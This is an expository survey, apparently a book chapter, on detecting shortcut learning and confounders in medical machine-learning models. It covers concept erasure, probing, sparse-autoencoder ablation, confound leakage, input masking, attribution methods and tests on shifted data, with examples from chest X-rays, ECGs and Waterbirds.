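A linear probe is a weak check on a linear removal method such as LEACE. On the data used to fit LEACE, the probe can't detect the erased attribute, even if the representation still encodes it nonlinearly. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase an attribute from image models' representations of face photographs, then probed for it, across 85 pairs of attributes and four models. On the fitting data, a linear probe had an AUC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new people, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55, because the eraser doesn't transfer perfectly. Small neural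 networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

Earlier work on word vectors had already shown how much information about a confounder can remain after attempts to remove it. One method for removing gender bias deleted the direction from "she" to "he", and another trained the vectors to keep gender in one dimension that users could then drop. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. It identified the original bias with 88.9% accuracy for the first method and 96.5% for the second, compared with 98.3% and 98.7% for ordinary vectors. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", so its original bias could be inferred from its neighbours. INLP has the same limitation. In Ravfogel and colleagues'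 experiments, it lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

How much this matters depends on the predictor. A linear predictor can make little use of information that only a neural network can extract, but a neural network, or the later layers of a language model, may well use it. The probe in step 2 should therefore be at least as flexible as the predictor.

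Adversarial removal is meant to hide the confounder from neural networks too. As with ShorT's gradient reversal, the network that produces the representation learns to predict the target while making it harder for a second predictor to predict the confounder. Hiding the confounder from one probe during training doesn't guarantee that it is hidden from later ones. Ravfogel and colleagues cite earlier work in which newly trained classifiers of the same type could often recover it. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training left about as much of the confounder as ordinary training on most of their datasets.

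*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compares adversarial training with methods that put the target and the confounder in separate parts of the representation. One task was detecting fluid around the lungs, with sex as the confounder. These methods helped when the confounding in the training data was strong, and they worked best when combined with rebalanced training data. Models with similar accuracy could still differ in how well they separated the confounder, so measuring accuracy doesn't replace probing the representation.

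The larger drawback of adversarial training for detecting a shortcut is that it produces a different network, as retraining on matched data does. *Shielded Representations* (2023) offers a nonlinear method that works on existing representations. The method resembles INLP but uses the gradients of neural probes to determine how to change each vector.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues also studied the detection of collapsed lungs, where the interpretive trap has practical consequences. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a detector can do well by recognising the tube. Of 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 3,196 showed a collapsed lung and 1,423 showed a tube. Of those with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung.

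The researchers took representations from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, and erased information about the tube using either ordinary LEACE or their own variant, which removes only the differences between images with a tube and images without one that share the same diagnosis. They then fitted new detectors of collapsed lungs to the erased representations. The table gives the AUC.

| Detector and test images | Nothing erased | LEACE | Erased within each diagnosis |
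|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all images | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Linear, only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Linear, collapsed lungs with a tube against images with neither | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Small neural network, all images | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Erasing the tube within each diagnosis lowered the AUC only to 0.865, so most of the fall from 0.907 to 0.731 came from LEACE removing signs of the collapsed lung itself. The larger fall therefore doesn't prove that the linear detector relied heavily on tubes. The second row supports this, because LEACE also lowered the score there, on images with no tube to spot.

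The covariance between the representation and the tube explains what went wrong. It has two parts:

Cov(z, tube) = average covariance within each diagnosis + q(1 − q) × (m₁ − m₀) × (r₁ − r₀)

Here q is the share of images with a collapsed lung, m₁ and m₀ are the average representations of images with and without one, and r₁ and r₀ are the shares of those two groups that have a tube. The last term exists because tubes and collapsed lungs occur together. It points along the difference between ill and healthy lungs, and LEACE has to cancel it too.

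The invented study of 2,000 people from the first section is an extreme case. Suppose the representation is a single number for whether the heartbeat is irregular. Irregular beats are slightly more common among the over-60s, but only because heart disease is more common in that group. To make the averages equal in both age groups, LEACE has to replace the number with a constant, so the AUC for heart disease falls from 0.70 to 0.50. Among people with the same diagnosis, rhythm is unrelated to age, so erasing age within each diagnosis changes nothing and the AUC stays at 0.70. With hundreds of dimensions, the damage is usually smaller, but it still comes from the correlation between the confounder and the diagnosis.

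Erasing within each diagnosis requires enough patients with every combination of diagnosis and tube status. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and the researchers had about 100 of these for fitting in each fold. If every patient with a collapsed lung had had a tube and no one else had, tube status would not have varied within either diagnosis, and the method could not have estimated what to erase.

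The neural network in the last row lost very little performance, but it may still have relied on information about the tube that remained in the representation. After LEACE, another neural network could still distinguish images with a tube from those without one within the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before removal. After the researchers' own method, the AUC was 0.767.

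That check has to be made within each diagnosis. Whether the lung had collapsed would by itself predict the tube with an AUC of 0.886. After LEACE, a network that saw only the representation reached 0.804. Comparing the two figures could lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the representation contained nothing about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

### Switching off features of a sparse autoencoder

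The methods so far look for directions that predict a label. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, first breaks the representation into features that people may be able to interpret. It turns each vector into a much longer list of features, most of them close to zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Researchers can set chosen features to zero before the reconstruction and run the predictor on the reconstructed vector.

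In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used this idea in a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found the features with the most influence on the classifier, and a person judged which concerned gender rather than profession. Switching those off made the classifier rely mainly on profession. SHIFT doesn't require data in which gender and profession vary separately, but it depends on someone interpreting the features correctly.

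In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a conference paper from April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues replaced that judgement with a calculation. They used photographs of skin tumours in which half of the benign cases, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, included a coloured bandage. They computed how strongly each feature correlated with the presence of a bandage and switched off the top 1%, without changing the classifier.

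With 25 labelled images from each combination of tumour and bandage, accuracy on malignant tumours with a bandage rose from 33.5% to 74.9% for the ResNet50 network and from 38.6% to 52.8% for AlexNet. Damage to the representation would normally lower accuracy, so a rise specifically in the cases where relying on the shortcut causes errors is better evidence of a shortcut than a general fall would be.

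ResNet50's average over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%, so the other three groups together lost nothing. This suggests that the improvement didn't come from a general shift towards calling tumours malignant. A more serious gap is that the paper reports no control with random features switched off, which would show how much the choice of features mattered. In a similar experiment with birds on land and water backgrounds, accuracy stayed about the same until the researchers had switched off more than 70% of the features.

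### When removal adds the confounder

Regressing out a confounder usually lowers the score but sometimes raises it. Hamdan and colleagues found that the score can rise because the regression adds information about the confounder to the representation, which they call confound leakage. Researchers may mistake such an increase for a sign that the confounder had been hiding the real signal.

Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and that it is 1 for 50% of women and 52% of men. It says almost nothing about sex, with an AUC of 0.51. Regressing out sex means subtracting each group's average:

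| | Feature was 0 | Feature was 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Men | −0.52 | 0.48 |

Each of the four values now occurs in only one sex. A linear predictor can't use this, but a decision tree can identify everyone's sex from the second decimal place and then use sex to predict the target. Rounded numbers can reveal sex in the same way. So can a learned representation with many exact zeros, because the subtraction turns those zeros into one value for women and another for men.

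Leakage can also occur with continuous features that aren't normally distributed. Suppose a feature is near 0 in half of men, near 10 in the other half, and near 5 in women. The averages are equal, so regression leaves the feature unchanged, and a decision tree can already tell the sexes apart. If the women's values are near 10 instead, they overlap with half of the men's. Regression then subtracts each sex's average, which separates the overlapping groups by moving the women's values into the gap between the two male clusters.

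Hamdan and colleagues saw the effect in a real medical task, predicting attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from 6,016 features of the speech of 126 people. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.71. The AUC rose to 0.86 after the researchers regressed out age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they regressed out only the depression score. They then shuffled each speech feature among the participants, which destroyed any connection with ADHD, and when they repeated the regression, the AUC was still 0.84. Most of the apparent ability to detect ADHD therefore came from the depression score, which the regression was supposed to remove.

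To see how common the problem could be, they took ten public datasets and used the target itself as the confounder, the most extreme case. Proper removal should have left nothing to predict, but performance rose in seven of the ten datasets with random forests and in eight with single decision trees. With linear models it fell, as it should. With weaker simulated confounders, five datasets showed possible leakage.

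Kuhles, Hamdan and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, say they nearly published such a result. They used 264 speech features from 231 healthy adults to predict 66 measures from cognitive tests, after regressing out sex, age and education. The predictions reached an R² above 0.1 for only two measures, both of them times on a test that involves connecting items in order. This agreed with earlier research, and they could have explained it by the attention and memory that speech and the test both require. But the predictions were worse without the regression.

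They then shuffled the speech features 1,000 times while keeping the link between the confounders and the test scores. About 20% of the shuffled runs matched or beat the original R² of 0.26 on the simpler part of the test, but only 1.7% matched or beat the original 0.205 on the harder part, so speech may contain some real information about scores on the harder part.

Shuffling the features before the regression is a useful check, but it can miss leakage that depends on how the features and the confounder vary together. In one simulation by Hamdan and colleagues, the leakage appeared only when they shuffled the features within each value of the confounder.

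LEACE and INLP avoid this problem because they compute the altered representation from the original one alone, so they can't add information about a person's age or sex that wasn't already there. Regression can add such information because it also uses the person's recorded confounder. In the chest X-ray study, regressing out the tube raised a neural network's AUC for detecting the tube within each diagnosis by 0.066 to 0.142, depending on the model.

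### Testing the predictions without removing anything

Many of these difficulties come from altering the representation. The partial confounder test, which Spisak (2022) introduced in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, needs only the target, the confounder and the predictions for each person. Its null hypothesis is that

prediction ⟂ confounder | target

which means that among people with the same value of the target, the predictions have no connection with the confounder. The test measures the association between predictions and confounder, then repeatedly shuffles the confounder in a way that preserves its relationship with the target. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the association is at least as strong as in the real data.

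This test gives the right answer in the case where the ablation was misleading. If the predictor has found a true signal that equals the target, everyone with the same target value gets the same prediction, whatever their age, so it passes. A predictor that uses only age fails because it gives older people higher scores than younger people with the same target value.

In the invented heart disease study, one predictor gives two points for an irregular heartbeat and one point for being over 60. Ill people average two points if they are over 60 and one point if they are younger. The test would detect this difference, even though the predictor's error rates at a threshold of two points are the same in both age groups. A predictor based only on heart rhythm gives ill people the same average in both groups.

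A yes-or-no target can cause a false alarm. If older patients tend to have more advanced heart disease, a sound predictor may give them higher scores than younger patients with the same diagnosis. Recording disease severity and using it as the target in the test would reduce the problem. With few people, the test can also miss a real dependence, so a high p-value is weak evidence that the predictor ignores the confounder.

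## Altering the input to see what the representation depends on

Researchers can change the input to a network, much as Pfungst did when he put blinders on a horse. For example, they can cover the lungs in an X-ray, or give every pulse recording the same heart rate, and run the altered version through the unchanged network. Unlike erasing a confounder from the representation, this doesn't require first finding it among hundreds of unlabelled numbers.

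Alterations are most informative in pairs, where one destroys the claimed signal but keeps the suspected confounder, and the other does the reverse. A single alteration is easy to misread because a predictor that uses both cues, and can get the right answer from either, may score almost as well when one is removed.

### Separating the timing of the pulse from its shape

Suppose researchers claim that the shape of the pulse wave reveals heart disease, and the suspected confounder is heart rate. They can make two altered versions of each test recording:

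- **Timing only:** They find the start of each beat and replace every beat with the same standard shape, stretched to fill the time until the next beat. This keeps the heart rate and any irregularity in the rhythm.
- **Shape only:** They stretch or squeeze every beat to the same length, such as one second, and join the beats together. This removes the rate and the rhythm but keeps the form of each beat.

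In the invented study of heart rate from the second section, 60% of the 1,000 ill people and 20% of the 1,000 healthy people have a fast pulse. Suppose 50% of the ill people and 10% of the healthy people also have an abnormal pulse shape, regardless of heart rate. The standard shape is normal, and the standard length corresponds to a normal heart rate. The table gives the AUC of four predictors.

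| Predictor gives a point for | Original | Timing only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast pulse | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| An abnormal shape | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Each of the two | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Having both together | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor that detects a fast pulse keeps its full score when only timing is left, which would refute the claim about shape. The predictor that needs both signs falls to chance in both tests, as would a network that the alterations had simply disrupted. Changing the standard shape can distinguish these two explanations for a chance score. With an abnormal pulse as the standard, the timing-only score of the predictor that needs both signs would rise to 0.70, so it is worth trying several standard shapes taken from real people.

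The procedure can also leak the information it is meant to remove. A one-minute recording contains 90 beats at 90 beats per minute and 60 beats at 60. If researchers stretch every beat to one second, the first recording lasts 90 seconds and the second still lasts 60, so the length reveals the heart rate. Keeping the same number of beats from everyone prevents this. Applying both alterations at once is a good check, because it should make all the recordings identical and the AUC exactly 0.50.

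A harder problem is that altered signals may be unlike anything in the training data. Real hearts don't produce sixty identical beats exactly one second apart, so nobody can be sure how a network will respond to such a signal. In *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) trained networks to take measurements from a single averaged heartbeat, then replaced one wave of the beat with a straight line. When they blanked out the last wave, the average error in the QT interval rose from 3 milliseconds to 47. This interval runs from the start of the heartbeat's main spike to the end of its last wave. Always guessing the population average would have given an error of only 22 milliseconds, so lost information can't explain the whole increase. The network must also have responded badly to the unfamiliar beat.

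One precaution is to cut the recordings into beats and rejoin them without changing anything else, to see how much damage the processing itself does. Another is to give each person the timing of a randomly chosen other person, so that the timing is realistic but unrelated to the diagnosis. Researchers can also fit a new predictor to the altered recordings but, as with erasure, that no longer tests the original predictor.

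### Published tests of timing and shape

*Privacy-preserving adaptive arrhythmia monitoring with wearable ECG* comes close to the full design. Its model classifies heartbeats from four numbers describing the intervals between beats and 64 describing the shape of the ECG. The researchers replaced each group of numbers in turn with its training-set average, without retraining the model. They looked at two kinds of extra beat. Supraventricular beats start in or near the upper chambers of the heart and typically come early but look fairly normal. Ventricular beats start in the lower chambers and have an abnormal shape. The F1 score accounts for both missed beats and false alarms, and 100% is perfect.

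| Input | Accuracy, all beats | F1, supraventricular | F1, ventricular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing and shape | 94.2% | 46% | 80% |
| Timing replaced | 93.7% | 0% | 82% |
| Shape replaced | 90.4% | 44% | 0% |

Each alteration eliminated detection of one kind of extra beat and left detection of the other almost unchanged. A general drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs would not produce this pattern, so the result is good evidence that the model uses timing to detect one kind and shape to detect the other. The lost detections barely affect overall accuracy because these extra beats are a small share of the total.

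Other studies contain one half of this design. In *SleepPPG-Net*, Kotzen, Charlton and colleagues (2022) trained a network to identify sleep stages from the whole pulse wave. Its median agreement with sleep experts was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared it with two benchmarks, one given only the pulse rate over time and the other given hand-designed measurements of timing and shape, and the better of these scored 0.69. An earlier network also reached 0.69 on recordings from the same health study, using only the heart rate from an ECG. Timing therefore probably accounts for most of the score. Heart rate is a legitimate signal for recognising sleep stages, but a claim about the shape of the wave would rest on the remaining 0.06, and some of that could come from differences between the networks.

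Shin, Noh and Choi (2022), in *Photoplethysmogram based vascular aging assessment using the deep convolutional neural network*, recorded the pulse inside the noses of 752 surgical patients. They computed one typical beat for each patient and resized all the beats to the same length and height. A network predicted age from these resized beats with an average error of 8.1 years. The age distribution in the paper implies that guessing the average age for every patient would have given an error of about 10.7 years, so the shape of a single beat contains information about age.

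However, stretching beats to the same length doesn't fully remove information about heart rate. Suppose the active part of a heartbeat lasts 0.40 seconds at 60 beats per minute and 0.34 seconds at 100. The whole beat lasts 1 second at the slower rate and 0.6 seconds at the faster one. After both beats are stretched to 1 second, the active part lasts 0.40 seconds in the slower beat and 0.57 in the faster one, so the faster beat is still easy to recognise.

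*The Rlign Algorithm for Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis through R-Peak Alignment* (Plagwitz, Bickmann and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in a public set of 21,799 ECGs. The paper's software can correct for it by stretching some parts of the beat more than others, based on how each part usually varies with heart rate. The corrected ECGs of people who don't follow the usual relationship will still look different, and that difference could be either a leftover trace of heart rate or a sign of disease.

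A network trained by Hicks and colleagues estimated heart rate from a single averaged beat with an average error of 1.6 beats per minute, compared with 8.6 for always guessing the average heart rate. Blanking out any one of the three main waves raised the error to at most 4.8, so the information is spread through the beat. Researchers who make shape-only recordings should therefore fit a probe for heart rate to the resulting representations. Any remaining trace of heart rate probably matters little for Shin and colleagues' result, because heart rate alone barely helped predict surgical patients' ages in *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction*.

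Plagwitz and colleagues also trained new classifiers on their altered ECGs, to sort them into normal recordings and four groups of heart problems. A neural network had an AUC of 0.87 on the original recordings and 0.89 on full-length recordings with the beats stretched to a standard length, with or without the correction. Evidently it could do this task without the heart rate. A support vector machine, a simpler classifier, improved from 0.62 to about 0.90. Stretching lines up the beats, which makes them easier for a simple classifier to compare, but it can't add information about the diagnosis. As with confound leakage, a higher score after refitting doesn't show that a confounder had been hiding the signal.

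### Covering parts of medical images

With medical images, researchers usually cover either the part that doctors examine or everything else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025), in *Mask of Truth*, did both with 93,203 chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect five conditions from the full images and from four masked versions. Two versions kept only the lungs and two removed them. In each pair, one mask followed the exact outline of the lungs and the other was a rectangular box around them.

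Removing the whole box around the lungs takes out a large part of the chest, including much of the heart. Networks trained and tested on what remained of the images still had an AUC of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A baseline given the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.72 and 0.60, so those three variables alone don't explain the result. A radiology resident looking at images without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present. One was an enlarged heart, which is still visible when the mask follows the outline of the lungs.

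This shows that the edges of the images contain information about the diagnosis, but not that a network trained on full images uses it. To test whether it does, the researchers ran the full-image networks on masked images. For all five conditions, these networks did better when the lungs were hidden than when only the lungs were visible. When the mask hid everything outside the exact outline of the lungs, three of the five AUCs were near or below 0.5.

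The comparison is somewhat biased against the lung-only images, because an exact outline of the lungs can cut off real signs of disease, such as those in the fluid around them or the heart between them. Performance improved markedly when the researchers kept the whole box. Keeping only the lungs also changed the networks' representations more than removing them did. The average cosine similarity to the representation of the full image was 0.76 with only the lungs and 0.90 without them. Even so, a network that depended mainly on the lungs should not perform so well when they are missing.

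Some of what the networks learned from the surroundings was probably specific to the dataset. On X-rays from another source, the network trained without the lung box scored 0.58 for fluid, while the one trained on full images scored 0.72.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to check for glaucoma. The disease damages the optic nerve, which exits the eye at a pale disc with a hollow in the middle called the cup. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a warning sign, but a large disc alone is not.

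| Part of the photograph shown | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.68 |
| Only the disc, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |

The networks perform best when the disc is visible and about as well as guessing when a box hides it. But a network could get this result by measuring the size of the disc without using the cup. The researchers therefore enlarged the mask slightly in the photographs of eyes with glaucoma and left it unchanged in the others. For the network trained on the disc alone, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried.

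This is strong evidence that the network responds to the size of the visible area. It doesn't show how much of the original 0.78 came from disc size, because the enlarged mask also revealed a ring of the surrounding eye that was absent from the training images. Masking can help researchers locate the information a network uses, but not determine whether it is a sound signal or a shortcut, since both can be in the same place.

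The outline of a mask can reveal information about what it covers. When the researchers removed exactly the disc, the hole had the disc's size and shape, which may be why the AUC was 0.58 and not 0.44. A box hides the shape, but it can still reveal the size unless the box is the same size in every image.

The eye photographs also show why how far a representation moves is a poor guide to what a predictor uses. Representations of photographs without the disc had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 to those of the full photographs, compared with 0.69 for photographs with only the disc. Yet the AUC was higher with only the disc. Cosine similarity reflects every change in the representation, including changes that don't affect the diagnosis, and a photograph without the disc still has most of its original pixels.

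### Explaining why two images have similar representations

Researchers need some idea of where to look before they can cover part of an input. Attribution methods are meant to provide this by estimating how much each part of the input contributed to the output, which is usually a prediction such as "pneumonia". A representation trained without labels makes no such prediction, so there is no obvious quantity to attribute.

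Kauffmann and colleagues solve this by explaining the similarity between two representations. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of features, one from each image. The calculation is simple if the representation is linear, so that each of its numbers is a weighted sum of the input features:

zₘ = Σᵢ wₘᵢxᵢ

The similarity between two images is then

z · z′ = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢx′ⱼ Σₘ wₘᵢwₘⱼ

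Each combination of i and j gives the share of the similarity that comes from one pair of features. Suppose a representation has two numbers. One is three times the amount of printed text in an X-ray, and the other is the amount of cloudiness in the lungs. If text and cloudiness are both 1 in each of two X-rays, their similarity is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, and 9 of the 10 comes from the text. Deep networks aren't linear, so BiLRP works backwards through the layers and divides up the similarity at each one.

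The researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, in the COVID-19 example from the first section. They had combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection that included both infected and uninfected patients. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6% overall, but it classified all the National Institutes of Health X-rays correctly and scored only 75.2% on the GitHub images, where its false positive rate was 40%.

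For pairs of X-rays from COVID-19 patients, BiLRP showed that much of the similarity came from text printed on both images. This fits the high false positive rate, because a classifier that responds to such text would have trouble separating infected from uninfected patients within the GitHub collection. Finding this didn't require knowing which source each image came from. However, BiLRP explains the representation, and a classifier might ignore the part that encodes text. Painting over the text and rerunning the classifier would test whether it does.

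The researchers did follow the maps with tests of this kind for everyday photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, treated two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. In pictures of fish, CLIP and two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people holding the fish. The researchers changed the test data so that the logo or the person no longer helped to identify the class.

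| Model and task | Change to the test data | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, types of truck | Logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR, types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins, types of fish | Only images with people, classes balanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |

These drops are fairly small, so the models must also have used other features. A network trained with labels was generally more stable under the same changes, which makes it less likely that the drops occurred only because the altered images are harder to classify.

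The logo affected the models differently. SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the garbage trucks by the trucks themselves. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the differences largely to how each model was trained. CLIP learns to match images with their captions, and text in an image helps it do so. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the middle tends to appear in both crops.

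Some shortcuts have no particular location. The same researchers studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects that compares each photograph, pixel by pixel, with pictures of defect-free products. An attribution method that separated coarse patterns from fine ones showed that the detector was responding partly to very fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out such detail, the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

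### Generating a counterfactual image

Covering a region of the X-ray doesn't work for an attribute such as sex, which affects the whole chest. Instead, one can generate a counterfactual image, which shows how the X-ray might have looked if the patient had been of the other sex but otherwise the same. If the diagnosis tends to change, the predictor is probably using sex.

Ma, Quinzan and colleagues built a test on this idea in *AI alignment in medical imaging* (2026). They compress each X-ray into a representation, alter that representation to remove information about the attribute, and use a diffusion model (a type of image generator) to produce a new X-ray for each value of the attribute. A statistical test then checks whether the predictor's output depends on that value. In simulations, the method flagged 96.1% of biased predictors but also 22.0% of fair ones.

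At that false alarm rate, a flagged predictor may well be fair. If 100 of 1,000 predictors are biased, the method would flag about 96 of them and 198 of the 900 fair ones, so two thirds of the alarms would be wrong. On real chest X-rays from two hospital datasets, the method flagged about 96% of the strongly biased predictors and about 15% of the least biased ones.

The test depends on the generator changing only the attribute. Ma and colleagues assume that an image comes from the attribute and other factors independent of it. But if a disease is more common in men, removing information about sex could also remove some signs of the disease, as LEACE did with collapsed lungs. The generator might then put those signs back when it produces a male chest, and a sound predictor would give the two images different scores and fail the test. Checking both images with an independent method of detecting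 the disease would help to identify this problem.

### What maps of important regions can miss

Sourget and colleagues also produced attribution maps with SHAP, a method that covers different combinations of patches in an image and estimates each patch's contribution from the changes in the output. In some X-rays, the maps showed that a network had used a pacemaker as well as the heart to detect an enlarged heart. This shortcut was easy to spot because doctors know what pacemakers are and why heart patients have them.

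In X-rays without the lungs, the maps highlighted places near the edges that had no obvious meaning. In the eye photographs they highlighted the disc, but a map can't show whether the network was comparing the cup with the disc or just measuring the disc. SHAP also explains one image at a time, so it can miss a pattern spread across a dataset, such as the noise from a particular scanner. A person looking at maps is therefore most likely to find shortcuts they already knew about.

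OSCAR, the method introduced in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, replaces some of this judgement with a calculation. It uses three networks. One is the disease detector under test (T), one detects the same disease but learned from data balanced on the suspected attribute (B), and one predicts the attribute (A). OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their importance to each network, and combines the rankings across the test set. It then computes the partial correlation between the rankings for T and A:

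(r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²))

Each r is the correlation between two rankings. T and A can overlap without a shortcut, because disease and sex may both be visible in the middle of the chest. Subtracting the overlap with B is meant to allow for this. If r_TA is 0.6 and the other two correlations are both 0.5, the result is 0.35 / 0.75 = 0.47, which suggests a shortcut. If r_TA were 0.25, the result would be zero.

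In tests on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, these correlations changed with how strongly the attribute and the target were associated in the training data. OSCAR can work even when people can't see the shortcut, but someone still has to name the attribute and train two extra networks. Like masking, it compares locations in the image, so it could not distinguish two features of the optic disc.

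A single ranking for a whole dataset can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore compute the maps for each image and group similar maps together. They found several patterns in each of five datasets, with different error rates. Their maps need careful reading, because a region can contribute to the shortcut score whether both networks give it more importance than expected or both give it less.

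An attention map is most useful when it leads to an experiment. One network in the study by Hicks and colleagues identified a person's sex from a single averaged heartbeat with 88.8% accuracy, and its attention maps highlighted the main spike, especially the downward slope. Blanking out the spike lowered accuracy to 62.4%, while blanking out the small wave before it lowered accuracy only to 87.5%. A simple classifier given a few measurements of the spike, including its height, width and timing, reached 73%, compared with 69% for the width alone. The maps highlighted the right part of the heartbeat, but those measurements explain only part of what the network had learned from it.

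## Testing under changed conditions

A shortcut fails when an incidental association changes, so the most direct test is to change the association and see whether performance holds. Researchers do this in three ways:

- They test the predictor at a new hospital or on a new device, where the association may be different.
- They test it on groups in which the usual association is reversed.
- They train new predictors on data in which they have planted an association of known strength.

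### Pneumonia and COVID-19 at new hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested it on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

| Test X-rays | AUC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.931 |
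| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did as well in Indiana, where it scored 0.815, as it did within either of the training hospitals, so the fall from 0.931 does not show a failure to recognise pneumonia in a new place. The pooled score of 0.931 was misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Recognising the hospital was therefore enough for a good score, as in the earlier example of diabetes in two cohorts. A predictor that used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861, and a separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources.

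Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The researchers later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours.

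Early COVID-19 detectors learned from data with even stronger confounding. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset in the usual way, combining 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from NIH with 408 X-rays with it from the GitHub collection, so any difference between the two sources was perfectly associated with the diagnosis. They also assembled a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They trained a detector on each dataset and tested it on both. The detectors achieved AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from their own datasets but only 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset, losing about half of their performance above chance.

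The researchers checked two other explanations for the drop in performance. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's complexity didn't cause it. The GitHub images came largely from scientific publications and might show unusually obvious disease, so the researchers tried counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Swapping the markers that show the left or right side of the body changed the detector's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, which is direct evidence that the detector used at least one shortcut.

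### Reversing the association in the test data

Reversing an association makes a shortcut easier to see than removing the association, as in the reweighted test of ECG models. Researchers can also check whether a dataset contains a suspected cue before testing a predictor on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect differences in sharpness or contrast between two classes of X-ray. These networks could separate positive from negative COVID-19 cases in COVIDx, a public collection, but not in three other datasets, so COVIDx contains such shortcuts.

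The best-known reversal test uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Of the 4,795 training images, 95% show a bird on its matching background. The other 240 are 184 images of landbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly.

Worst-group accuracy exposes a model's reliance on the background. Researchers divide the test images into four groups by bird type and background, compute the accuracy in each, and report the lowest. The background-only model would score 0%, because it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong.

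In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
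| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| None (trained on grey backgrounds) | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The networks in the second and third rows did badly when the background was misleading. But with the background gone, they recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. They had learned what the birds look like, but they also relied on the background.

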